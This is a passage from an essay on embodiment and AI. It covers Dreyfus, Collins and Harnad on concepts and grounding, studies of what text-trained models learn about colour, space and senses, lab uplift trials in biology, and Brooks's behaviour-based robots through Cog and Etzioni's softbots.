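The choice of judge may matter more than the length of the test. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing" to argue that whether a model has passed depends on which of these the judge engages in. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. Kapor's smart judge would spend two hours looking for inconsistencies in the computer's life story and trying the tricks that worked best in the short games. Jones and Bergen propose tests that last hours, with expert interrogators or rewards for interrogators who answer correctly.

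Kurzweil has been slow to claim he has won his bet. In June 2014 the organisers of a London event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, after it convinced a third of the judges in five-minute chats that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. As far as is publicly known, the bet was still unsettled in late 2026, with three years to go.

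Kapor may yet win his bet, but his argument has fared badly. He expected a machine that had read a library to be as easy to spot as a savant who knows facts and little else. LLaMa-3.1 was roughly such a machine, and after 15 minutes people were no better than chance at telling it from a person. If it lacks most of what people know from experience, this is very hard to detect in ordinary conversation.

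### Written advice and work by hand

A person can talk like a climber without being able to climb, and biologists have measured a similar gap between advice and practice. Laboratory work is a good place to look for this gap because published papers omit much of what experienced people know about why an experiment failed.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, covers practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. Each question requires identifying all the correct statements in a list. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives specialists' accuracy as 21.1 percent on the questions that don't need images. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model did better than 94 percent of the expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. The models had evidently learned from text, or worked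 out from other things in text, knowledge that people usually acquire at the bench. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge, which people can put into words, and enough of them had done so.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether people with little or no experience of complex biology could gain this advantage by using models. The 57 participants worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The researchers also had scores on four sets of problems from experts who had used the internet without AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using them as effectively as possible.

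The advantage nearly disappeared in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had hardly any laboratory experience. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked on five tasks without human guidance. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of the time. The main measure was how many people completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

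So few people finished that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction. Other measures slightly favour the models. In the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even the top of that range is well below the fourfold gain in on-screen accuracy, although the two studies measured different things.

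Hong and colleagues point out that tests on a screen don't capture hands-on skill, which they call "somatic tacit knowledge". Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single model, which supports this explanation. A video shows where the hands go and how fast they move, which is hard to describe in writing.

But tacit knowledge can't explain the whole result. One of the core tasks called for specialised analysis and the right choice of materials, and the models often got these wrong. These were ordinary mistakes about things people do write down, and newer models may make fewer of them. The participants may also have asked poor questions, as the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues seem to have done. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, and 60 percent of them uploaded images, but heavier users did no better in the one task where enough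 people succeeded to make a comparison.

The trial also had no group that could question an experienced virologist through the same chat window. If people with that help also rarely finished, the difficulty would be in learning manual work from written messages, whoever writes them. If they did much better, that would mean specialists can put into words something useful that the 2025 models had not learned.

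## Does a learner need a human body to form human concepts?

The novices in the laboratory trial lacked manual skill, but they knew what a bottle, a spill and a steady grip were. Dreyfus doubted that a machine without a body could learn even that much. By 1992 he accepted that his argument against rules did not apply to neural networks, which learn from examples. But he now saw no reason why a network should extend those examples to new cases as people do.

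### Everything resembles everything else

*Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) starts from the point, accepted by builders of neural networks, that a useful network must generalise, or respond correctly to new cases of the same type as its examples. But any two things are alike in countless ways. A teaspoon and a bus, for example, are both heavier than a feather, and neither can cut hair. People don't notice most of these similarities, so they forget that a set of examples never settles which similarity matters.

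Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out that when an intelligence test asks for the next number in a series, more than one answer can fit equally well. If the series begins 2, 4, 8, someone who sees doubling will answer 16, while someone who sees the gaps growing by two will answer 14. The test counts 16 as correct because most people find doubling more natural. A network that answers 14 has generalised, but not as people do. In *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, another version of the paper, Dreyfus allowed that one might call this "an alien sort of intelligence", but he thought such a network would still be unable to learn human skills or find its way about in the human world.

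The brothers make the same point with the legend of the army's tank detector, which learned to spot shadows instead of tanks. In their telling, the network even passed a test on photographs that the researchers had held back from training, because those photographs were taken on the same sunny and cloudy days.

The story of a program that learned to recognize lighting instead of tanks is probably untrue. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions and found that they contradict one another and that none leads back to an actual experiment. He traces the story to the 1960s, when researchers were trying to detect tanks in photographs. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin apparently asked at a conference whether their program might be responding to the lighting, and people later retold his question as a result. But programs do make this kind of mistake, as John Zech and colleagues found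 in 2018 when they studied neural networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, which helped them predict pneumonia because it was much more common at some hospitals than at others. They often did worse on X-rays from hospitals they had not seen.

Neither case shows that a network needs a body. The army could have avoided its error by photographing its tanks in all weathers. In 1992 the Dreyfus brothers concluded instead that a network must share "size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization with the human brain". That list doesn't include a body, although Hubert Dreyfus had long argued on other grounds that the body matters. In his later papers, the body became central to his argument about networks.

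### How a body would narrow the choice

If examples don't determine what counts as similar, it is puzzling that people agree on it so well. Dreyfus thought that people's brains and bodies rule out most possible similarities before learning begins.

The brain's structure partly determines which things a person treats as alike. A door still looks rectangular as it swings open, even though its image on the eye changes shape, and nobody needs labelled examples to learn that it is the same door. The body also determines what a learner meets early and often. A baby constantly handles things within reach, so how it grips them becomes an obvious basis for sorting them. Needs narrow the possible groupings further, because people come to treat two situations as alike when the same response satisfies a need in both. For a neural network, a researcher usually decides what counts as success.

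Dreyfus took from Merleau-Ponty the idea of an "intentional arc", a loop between skill and perception. Experience changes how things look to a person, which changes what the person does, and the result changes how things look the next time. *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* gives the example of a chair, which looks like something to sit on partly because human knees bend the right way, unlike a flamingo's. The person must also have learned to sit and come from a culture that uses chairs. In traditional Japan, a chair would not have looked like something to sit on.

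"Maximal grip" is the tendency to keep adjusting until one has the best hold on a situation, without first working out what that would be. Visitors to a gallery step back from a large painting until they can take in both the whole and the details. A good tennis player feels that a swing is slightly off and corrects it, but couldn't say what angle the racket should make with the court. Dreyfus compared this to a soap bubble, which becomes a sphere because each bit of film responds to the forces next to it, without anything in the film representing a sphere.

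He found a possible mechanism in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. In Freeman's theory, experience shapes a landscape of possible brain states, with hills and valleys, and brain activity tends to run downhill. The slope at each point gives the direction of improvement, so the brain doesn't need a map showing where the bottom is. (The training of a neural network also goes downhill step by step, without a map of where the lowest penalty lies.)

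A network without a body has no up or down, no front or back, no inside or outside, and no feelings about success and failure. Dreyfus concluded in 2002 that the odds were "overwhelming" against such a network seeing the similarities people see, and that it would strike us as "hopelessly stupid". He had made a firmer claim in the 1996 paper, that networks would not acquire human skills until engineers put them into robots with bodies like ours.

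Dreyfus allowed one exception in the same paper: a being with no body could master chess by playing on an imagined board. It would need only a way to take in the position and a way to change it. AlphaZero later had only these. So the argument for a human body has to rest on subjects where the body's shape and needs make a difference.

Dreyfus had earlier argued, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that only beings with bodies can recognise patterns in the ordinary human way, because people's expectations about a whole thing shape how they see its parts. The same haze on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Speech was his most striking example, since listeners hear the same sound wave as different speech sounds depending on what they expect the speaker to mean. He thought further progress towards a machine that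 takes dictation was unlikely.

Phones now take dictation well, using networks that learned from recordings and transcripts how the surrounding words affect the interpretation of each sound. Dreyfus was right that context matters, and in 1972 he was criticizing computers that followed hand-written rules. But he also said that people can use context this way because they have bodies, and a network can evidently learn to do it without one.

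### Madeleine and the talking lion

In the television programme that set Lenat against Dreyfus, Lenat argued against the need for a body by citing a woman called Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She was blind from birth, used a wheelchair and couldn't use her hands to read braille. She was intelligent and fluent, and had learned about the world from conversation and from books that people read to her. Lenat argued that if she could acquire common sense in this way, so could a computer.

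Dreyfus replied in the 1992 introduction that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She had physical and emotional feelings and a body with an inside and an outside, and other people could move her around in the world. She was also an expert at dealing with people. She could therefore imagine herself in the situations she heard about. Dreyfus suggested that nobody can get common sense from books without such bodily skills and imagination. Sacks's account gives him some further support. Madeleine learned to use her hands at about 60 and was soon modelling heads in clay, so her hands had been able to feel all along.

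The sociologist Harry Collins sided with Lenat. In *Embedded or embodied?* (1996), he accused Dreyfus of confusing the characteristics of a group with those of its members. He later developed this distinction in *The New Orthodoxy*, where he agreed that the bodies of a species shape its language, since creatures that never sat down would hardly have a word for chairs. But he argued that an individual can learn the language with very little of the usual body, perhaps only a brain, ears and a larynx. He compared this to a rabbit that has lost two legs but can still father a perfectly formed rabbit. In the same way, a person's injuries need not show in their language.

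Dreyfus and Collins also disagreed about Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Dreyfus thought this was because a lion's body gives it different concepts, so a creature with a lion's legs would not share our concept of a chair. Collins answered that it was because lions live among other lions. He argued that a cub capable of speech and raised among people would learn to recognise chairs as it learned to speak, "in spite of its funny legs".

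Collins supported his view with experiments as well as thought experiments. Colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among others talking about colour, passed as people with normal colour vision in tests like Turing's. Collins's own success among the gravitational-wave physicists also supported his view. Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007), in *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, debated what such results show. Guo (2026), in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition*, reviews the dispute and identifies the main weakness in the evidence, which is that every participant was an adult who had already formed concepts with the help of a body. A proper test would be unethical because, according to Guo's account of the 2007 exchange, it would require keeping a child from birth in a machine that blocked out nearly all sensation and letting the child do nothing but talk with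 Collins.

Collins later softened his position. In *Interactional Imogen* (2020), he observes that cats and dogs hear people talking all their lives and never join in, so growing up among speakers isn't enough. A learner also needs the right kind of brain. Madeleine, unlike a computer, had inherited a human brain, which evolved together with upright walking, skilful hands and speech. She also had a sense of gravity, movement, and front and back. Collins admitted that a computer might need these senses too, but thought nobody had shown that it would. If engineers could build something equivalent to a human brain, he expected it could join a society through talk alone.

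Collins refused to concede that people must practise an activity to understand it. Dreyfus's position implied that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level. Collins thought this was plainly false. He also thought that if Dreyfus were right, large organisations would be impossible, because their managers have to understand work they can't do themselves.

According to Guo, Dreyfus held that machines would fail the Turing test until they had bodies much like ours. Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed test until someone found a way to embed it in "lived social life", and said nobody had any idea how to do that. Language models without bodies have since passed for people, and for most of their training their only contact with social life was through what people had written. The tests they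 passed could have been much harder, but the Finnish one used a game that Collins had helped to develop.

### Words without things

A model trained only on text forms whatever concepts it has without ever seeing, touching or moving anything. This is close to an experiment that nobody could do on a child, though the comparison isn't exact, because a model is trained on far more words than any child hears.

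In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the difficulty such a learner faces the symbol grounding problem. The problem is how the symbols inside a system can mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who interpret them. Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean.

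He proposed to break the circle by tying some basic words directly to what the senses can pick out. Other words can then be defined in terms of these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and hears that a zebra is a striped horse, can identify the first zebra they meet. Lenat's plans for Cyc had run into the same issue. He wanted to analyse metaphors down to basic notions such as up, inside, pain and cold. Dreyfus remarked that people get all these notions from having a body, and that this didn't seem to bother Lenat.

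Harnad's zebra also helps identify what a text-trained model could be missing. The model might learn from text how colours are related, for example that orange is closer to red than to blue, and still be unable to say which colour a particular object is until somebody connects the model to a camera.

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether language models trained only on text capture the relations between colours. They measured the distances between the models' internal representations of colour words and compared them with distances in a standard colour space, which is designed so that colours that look alike to people lie close together. The two sets of distances matched significantly better than chance. The match was better on average for warm colours than for cool ones, possibly because languages tend to describe warm colours more precisely.

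A year later Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much help a language model needs to connect words with things. They gave models a few examples that linked words to positions on a grid, or to numerical codes for colours. Smaller models did poorly, but GPT-3 learned the words in the examples and could also apply several related words that the examples had left out. A model that has learned how "left", "right", "up" and "down" are related may need to be shown only some of them.

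Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for a map of the world in 2023. They gave the names of tens of thousands of places to Llama 2, a family of text-trained models, and recorded the numbers inside the network as it processed each name. Then they searched for a simple formula of the form

*latitude = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b*

where the *h*s are the network's internal numbers and the *w*s and *b* are constants, the same for every place. They found a second formula for longitude and tested both on places they had not used to find the constants. In the largest model, the formulas accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in position across the world. For places within New York City the figure was only about 36 percent. The model had a good map of the world and a poor one of Manhattan, as one might expect of a learner that had only read about both.

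Results for the senses are more mixed. Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to rate how alike two musical pitches, colours, tastes or other sensations are, given only a description of each in words or numbers. The ratings correlated significantly with people's for all six kinds of sensation tested. They also reproduced the spiral arrangement of pitch, in which notes an octave apart sound alike. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, had no particular advantage with colours.

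### Smelling, seeing and kicking

Qihui Xu and colleagues published the most thorough comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They used two existing collections in which thousands of people had rated English words. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same questions about the 4,442 words that appear in both collections, such as "flower", "hoof", "humorous" and "swing".

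The questions fall into three groups. Some ask about qualities that have little to do with the body, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. Others ask how strongly people experience what the word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The rest ask how much people experience it by moving the foot, hand, mouth, head or torso. The researchers then measured how well the models' ratings correlated with people's. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together across the words, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

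The match was closest for questions that have little to do with the body, weaker for the senses, and weakest for movement. Dreyfus would have predicted this order. Xu's group also compared whole patterns of ratings, because agreement on single questions can hide differences. Pasta and roses might both score highly for smell, but people find pasta much more like noodles than like roses because of how it looks and tastes.

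The two models that had learned from images, GPT-4 and Gemini, were closer to people on questions related to vision. This suggests that a network can make up for some of what text lacks by learning from pictures, without a body that moves. The evidence is weaker than for the main result, since GPT-4 was a stronger model than GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Marjieh's group had found no special benefit for colour.

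The study doesn't rule out that text contains information about movement. The models were several generations behind those of late 2026, and a better model might learn more from the same text. People also seldom write about which body part they use to do something, because everyone knows. But the order of the results is hard to explain if having a body makes no difference.

### Judging likeness from pictures

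Researchers can test Dreyfus's argument directly on networks that learn from images, by using pictures in which two kinds of similarity conflict. In work presented in 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the outline of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the surface, people's matched the shape 96 percent of the time, and those of a standard network of the period only 22 percent. The network had learned to name objects from more than a million photographs labelled by people, but, just as Dreyfus had described, it relied on a different kind of similarity from the one people use, which fitted the labels nearly as well.

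The difference had mostly disappeared by 2023, when researchers at Google reported that a much larger network, with 22 billion weights, classified images by shape 87 percent of the time. Its size and the far larger collection of images it learned from had brought it most of the way to the human preference without a body.

Changde Du and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of similarity, giving models three objects at a time and asking which was the odd one out. There is no correct answer for a hammer, a banana and a parrot, so the choice shows which similarity it was based on. The researchers collected 4.7 million choices, covering 1,854 objects, from a language model that received the objects' names and a model that could process pictures. A set of 66 characteristics, most of which a person could interpret, best explained the choices. The objects fell into groups much like those that people's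 choices produce. However, the models relied more on an object's category, while people also gave weight to its appearance.

Dreyfus had said that a disembodied network was overwhelmingly unlikely to detect the same similarities that people do. But two quite different networks detected most of them, at least for everyday objects.

### Finding the way around a room

Models have had more trouble with space as seen by someone moving through it. In late 2024 Jihan Yang and colleagues introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about videos filmed by someone walking through real rooms. A typical question is whether the stove would be to the left or right of a person standing by the fridge and facing the table. People scored 79 percent on a sample of the questions, while the best model at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45 percent on the full set.

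The models could usually recognise the objects and follow the question. They failed most often at working out the layout, especially when they had to turn the camera's view into a plan of the room or imagine the view from somewhere else. Asking them to reason step by step in words didn't help, though it helps with many other problems. Having them first draw a simple map of the room improved their judgements of distance. People did far better than the models on questions about direction and arrangement, but their lead was much smaller when estimating sizes and distances in metres, which people aren't very good at either.

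Zhongang Cai and colleagues tested GPT-5 on eight collections of spatial problems soon after its release in August 2025. It was the strongest model yet, but it still did much worse than people on many of the problems. Models also fell further short of people on spatial problems than on other kinds. The leading models have improved a great deal since, and during 2026 they overtook untrained people on SimpleBench, whose spatial questions are written stories.

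These failures fit Dreyfus's account quite well. Left, right, near and behind are relations to a body, and children learn them by moving about. But the gap shrinks from one model to the next, so it looks more like a shortage of suitable experience than a barrier. A network can also get experience of moving viewpoints from video or a simulated world, without anything like human limbs.

### Borrowed likeness

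Dreyfus was right that examples don't settle what counts as similar, and that something else has to narrow the choice. The network that classified a picture by its elephant skin rather than its cat outline shows that this is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. His conclusion that the learner's own body has to narrow the choice has held up less well.

A language model gets much of what a body would provide from text written by people who have bodies. He said that the body determines which things a learner encounters early and often. A model encounters things as often as people write about them, and people write mostly about things whose size and kind matter to humans. He also said that success depends on the learner's needs. A model in training succeeds when it predicts what a person wrote next, so it does better if it categorizes things as the writer did. Someone who writes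 that they stood on a chair to reach a shelf has recorded something about knees, arms and height, which a model can learn from without having a body.

This is close to what Collins said about languages and species. His lion cub didn't need human legs because human legs had already shaped the language its companions spoke. His later suggestion, that a learner might need a brain that had evolved in a human body, has fared less well, because the networks that learned from text have no such brain. But they needed far more language than Madeleine ever heard, so a human brain may still explain how she learned from so little.

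Only a narrower version of the claim Dreyfus made in 1996 and 2002 holds up. A learner without a body can acquire most human concepts well enough to talk about them and sort pictures by them. Its grasp is weakest where he would have expected, in concepts that depend on moving a body and on seeing a place from within it. His account of how people acquire concepts may also be correct, since a machine that learns from human writing starts with the results of that process. He was mainly concerned with coping, such as sitting down on a chair or catching a cup before it falls, and none of these experiments tested that.

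## Must intelligence be built from robots upwards?

To test his plan of working up from insects to people, Brooks and his group at MIT built robots in the late 1980s that kept out of people's way, scrambled over rough ground and collected drink cans. The main papers are *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), whose title Dreyfus later reused, and *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991). Some colleagues suspected Brooks of exaggerating to pull the field towards a sensible compromise. He denied it, and wrote that his approach could "cover the whole story".

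### The argument from evolution

Brooks's main reason for starting with robots was the timeline of evolution. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish 550 million years ago, insects 450 million and mammals 250 million. The immediate predecessors of the great apes appeared 18 million years ago, and people in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old, and expert knowledge goes back only a few hundred years. If those 3.5 billion years were a single day, people would appear about a minute before midnight, and writing in the last eighth of a second.

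He concluded that language, reasoning and expertise must be "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By this essence he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. He thought this ability was the hard part because it had taken most of evolution's time to develop.

Some of Brooks's dates are wrong (he has dinosaurs arriving about 100 million years too early), but his argument doesn't depend on them. His inference is a bigger problem. He considered the possibility that evolution sped up because symbols had emerged, in which case AI researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He answered that robots relying on symbols performed worse than his own. That was true, but the robots were only getting around rooms, so their performance isn't evidence about reasoning.

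The cognitive scientist David Kirsh offered another explanation for the timing in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). People with language can store what they learn and teach it to their children, and culture changes much faster than genes. The higher abilities may therefore have developed quickly, however complicated they were.

The argument also conflates the claim that perception and movement are harder to build than reasoning with the claim that reasoning has to be built on top of them. Evolution had to work with animals that could already move and feed themselves, because any others left no descendants. An engineer can supply a machine with power, so it doesn't need to move or feed itself before it can reason. The history of life therefore gives some support to Brooks's claim that perception and movement are harder, but much less to his claim that they have to come first.

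### Situated and embodied

Brooks was reacting against an earlier generation of robots, such as Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, and the Cart, which Moravec worked on at Stanford. Both used their sensors to build a model of their surroundings, planned a path through the model and then tried to follow it. They were extremely slow, mostly because building the model took so long, and they needed their surroundings to stay the same. The Cart lost track of its position because shadows moved with the sun.

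Brooks proposed that a robot keep sensing the world instead of relying on an internal model of it. "The world is its own best model", he wrote, since it is always up to date and contains every detail. This is the idea behind situatedness. Embodiment means that the robot also has a body. In Brooks's 1991 definition, its actions are "part of a dynamic with the world" and immediately affect its own sensations.

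A machine can have either property without the other. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) gives an example of each combination.

| | Not embodied | Embodied |
|---|---|---|
| **Not situated** | A running program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | A robot that someone throws into the air, which senses only its own motion and moves its limbs to stop spinning before a net catches it |
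| **Situated** | A robot face that sees, hears and talks to a person, with suitable words, tone and expressions | A warehouse cart that steers around people and moves at a light push on its handle, however heavy its load |

The robot in the air must control its own weight and momentum but has no information about the room. The talking face responds closely to the person in front of it but never pushes against anything, so Brooks doesn't count it as really embodied. The cart is a product of his current company, Robust.AI.

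In 1991 he gave a practical reason for insisting on bodies. Researchers who test a program in a simulation can easily overestimate how realistic the simulation is. With a physical robot, he found, the puzzles that had seemed to need symbolic reasoning seldom came up, while sensing and moving, which had been thought minor problems, were serious obstacles.

His other reason concerned the difficulty that Harnad illustrated with a Chinese dictionary, in which symbols are defined only by more symbols. Brooks answered that "the world grounds regress", and that an agent that doesn't perceive and take part in the world has only "random symbols". Text-trained models cast much more doubt on this reason than on the first.

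### Three layers on one robot

In Brooks's method, behaviour-based robotics, an engineer builds a robot from layers of simple behaviours, each linking sensing directly to action. In older designs, separate parts of the program handled perception, the world model and planning, and none could do anything alone. Each of Brooks's layers works without the ones above it, so engineers can test it on the robot before adding the next. He called his particular design the subsumption architecture, because each new layer subsumes, or takes in, the ones below.

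His first robot, Allen, sensed its surroundings with sonar, which measures distance by timing echoes. Brooks describes three layers.

The lowest layer avoids obstacles. It treats every echo as a push away from whatever caused it, with a strength of

*push = 1 / distance²*

and adds the pushes together, taking account of their directions. If the total is large enough, the robot moves that way. Suppose a person stands one metre in front of Allen and there is a wall two metres to its left. The person contributes a push of 1 backwards and the wall a push of 0.25 to the right, so Allen backs away and drifts slightly right. A separate reflex stops the robot if it is moving forwards and something is right in front of it. With only this layer, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody came near, then scurried off.

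The next layer makes the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so, it picks a random direction and adds a push in that direction to the sum. If that push is 2 to the right, the total in the example becomes 1 backwards and 2.25 to the right. This total replaces the avoidance layer's command, but it still includes the pushes from the person and the wall, so Allen can wander without bumping into them.

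The top layer lets Allen explore by using the sonar to find a distant place and setting a course for it, which replaces the random direction. Obstacles still divert the robot, so this layer also measures how far and in which direction Allen has travelled, and corrects the course.

A higher layer overrides a lower one by tapping into one of its wires, without a central program having to decide which layer is in charge. In the version Brooks described in 1990, a message from the higher layer replaces the lower layer's messages and blocks them for two ticks of the robot's clock, about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots. The higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stops, the lower layer's commands get through again.

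### Herbert, Genghis and the Roomba

Jonathan Connell programmed a more ambitious robot, Herbert, to wander around offices and take empty soda cans from people's desks. Its behaviours never sent messages to one another. One of them used a laser to find can-shaped objects and lined the robot up with them. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and began a search when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take away a can that a person handed to it. To get home, Herbert followed rules such as turning left after going south through a door. It used one set of rules when its hand was open and another when it was holding a can.

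Herbert kept no information for more than three seconds. People watching it thought it was making maps and planning routes, and Brooks concluded that observers readily assume a machine's internal processes are more complex than they are.

Herbert's test results were more modest than its design. Brooks reports that it found cans reliably in some tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times and navigated for many hours. But he mentions only one run in which it did the whole job, from setting out to returning with a can. Part of the problem was that its chips worked loose, on average within 15 minutes.

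Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing a kilogram, walked over rough terrain. The layers of its program let it stand, then walk without sensing anything, then adjust to the forces on its legs and lift its feet over obstacles. Further layers used heat sensors to make it walk only when a person was present, and to follow that person. No part of the program tracked the position of the whole body, or even of a whole leg. According to Brooks, his team added each ability without changing the earlier ones.

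Brooks rejected a central, symbolic description of the world that a separate planner would consult. Critics thought he opposed all internal models of the world, which he said was a misreading. Another of his group's robots, Toto, made a map of the walls and corridors it passed and used it to find its way back to them. Each place on the map was a small program that exchanged signals with its neighbours.

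Brooks's approach succeeded commercially in floor cleaning. In 1991 he had used a floor-cleaning robot as an example of a machine that must choose well among its behaviours. By then he had co-founded the company iRobot with Colin Angle, who had built Genghis, and Helen Greiner. In 2002 it began selling the Roomba, a round vacuum cleaner whose early models had no map of the room. They spiralled, followed walls, turned away from furniture after bumping into it and backed off from stairs. iRobot went on to sell tens of millions of home robots. The Roomba showed that simple reactions can do a useful job in an ordinary, untidy house, but poor choices matter unusually little in vacuuming, since a robot that takes an inefficient route still cleans the carpet. In 2015 iRobot introduced a model that made maps using a camera.

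### Kirsh's objection

Kirsh took Brooks to be claiming that 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts. By a concept he meant the ability to recognise what several things have in common, and to think about whether something else might have it too. He agreed that a startling amount of behaviour can do without this. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, for instance, can be guided by the pieces, because their shapes show whether they fit and a correct move never spoils a later one.

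Unlike in a jigsaw, what a creature can sense now often doesn't settle what it should do. People have to predict what others will do and prepare for dangers that are out of sight. They follow recipes and take advice from people who see things from a different position. They work out how much paper they need to wrap a parcel, and they say things nobody has said before. Even making tea for guests involves counting them, checking that there are enough cups and biscuits, and loading the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlour, as well as pouring and stirring.

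Kirsh also doubted that Brooks's robots could apply a skill to new objects. If a robot's grasp depends on a red streak and a shiny round surface, it may work on cola cans and fail on coffee cups. An engineer can add a behaviour for cups, but the next object may need another. The rules about birthday presents had much the same problem, except that here the programmer is adding behaviours instead of rules.

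In 1990 Brooks listed how to combine more than about a dozen behaviours among the problems his approach had to solve soon. In 1991 he reported that his robots could learn when to use the behaviours they had. One six-legged robot learned to coordinate its legs in a minute or two, using a switch on its belly that signalled failure. But his laboratory hadn't found a way for a robot to learn an entirely new behaviour, and an attempt using simulated evolution had failed. So people had to write the behaviours, just as Lenat's staff had to write Cyc's facts.

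Other engineers who tried subsumption had more trouble with it than Brooks had with Genghis. Their higher layers interfered with the lower ones, so a small change to a lower layer could require redesigning the whole controller. Letting behaviours communicate through the world often failed too, because very similar situations called for different actions depending on the context. During the 1990s many robot builders put a conventional planner on top of fast reactive layers. Brooks had already dismissed that compromise, which he thought would only postpone the planner's difficulties.

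Kirsh was right that insect-like robots would not simply scale up to human-level intelligence. Although he defended symbolic representations, he allowed that a machine might have concepts without containing anything engineers could identify as symbols. Large neural networks fit that description better than either Cyc or Herbert does.

### Cog

In 1992 Brooks and his students began building a humanoid robot, Cog, without first working up through reptiles and mammals. In a 1993 plan, he and Lynn Andrea Stein expected Cog to learn to think by building on its bodily experience and taking on increasingly abstract tasks. Cog's human shape followed from an idea that Brooks had discussed in 1991 and Dreyfus shared, that people's concepts come from the experience of having a human body.

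Cog had a head with cameras for eyes, a torso and two arms, but no legs. It learned to reach towards things it saw by comparing where it was looking with where its hand ended up. It could turn a crank, saw wood and play with a Slinky, using springy arms and simple circuits that fell into rhythm with whatever it was holding. It could nod back at a person who nodded. Late in the project, researchers had it poke objects on a table so that it could tell from the movement where an object ended and the background began.

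The poking experiment is a good example of what a body can add, since a camera alone may not show that a cube and the table under it are separate things. But Cog's abilities remained a collection of demonstrations, mostly of things a small child can do, and never led to the abstract thought in the plan. Work on the robot had ended by 2003, and it went on display at the MIT Museum.

It is hard to say why this approach stalled. Brooks suspected that everyone was missing some mathematical idea about living systems. A less mysterious explanation is the reliance on handmade behaviours. Kirsh's remark about culture suggests another explanation, that Cog had to learn from its own experience in one laboratory, whereas a child soon learns from what other people tell it. Cog never reached that stage, but language models later began with it, using an enormous written record of what people had learned.

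### Robots made of software

In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Oren Etzioni accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but said that robots were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for this. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, because it changes while the agent is working and the agent can't know everything in it. Researchers can also experiment with software cheaply, without the problems of noisy sensors and slippery objects, which Etzioni considered a distraction from the central questions of AI.

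His group at the University of Washington built such agents and called them softbots. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes one named Rodney. It used commands the way a robot uses sensors and motors, some to list the files in a directory, for example, and others to move or compress them. A user could ask Rodney to watch a bulletin board for posts containing the word "bicycle", or to compress at midnight any file over ten megabytes that nobody had changed for a week. Rodney then planned a series of commands, ran some of them to get missing information, and tried something else if a step failed. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) presents a later version that could also send mail and use the early web.

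Software agents in 2026 do this kind of work on a far larger scale. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents browse the web, send email and make purchases for their users. Like Rodney, these agents act, examine the result and choose what to do next, so they are situated in roughly Brooks's sense even though they have no bodies.

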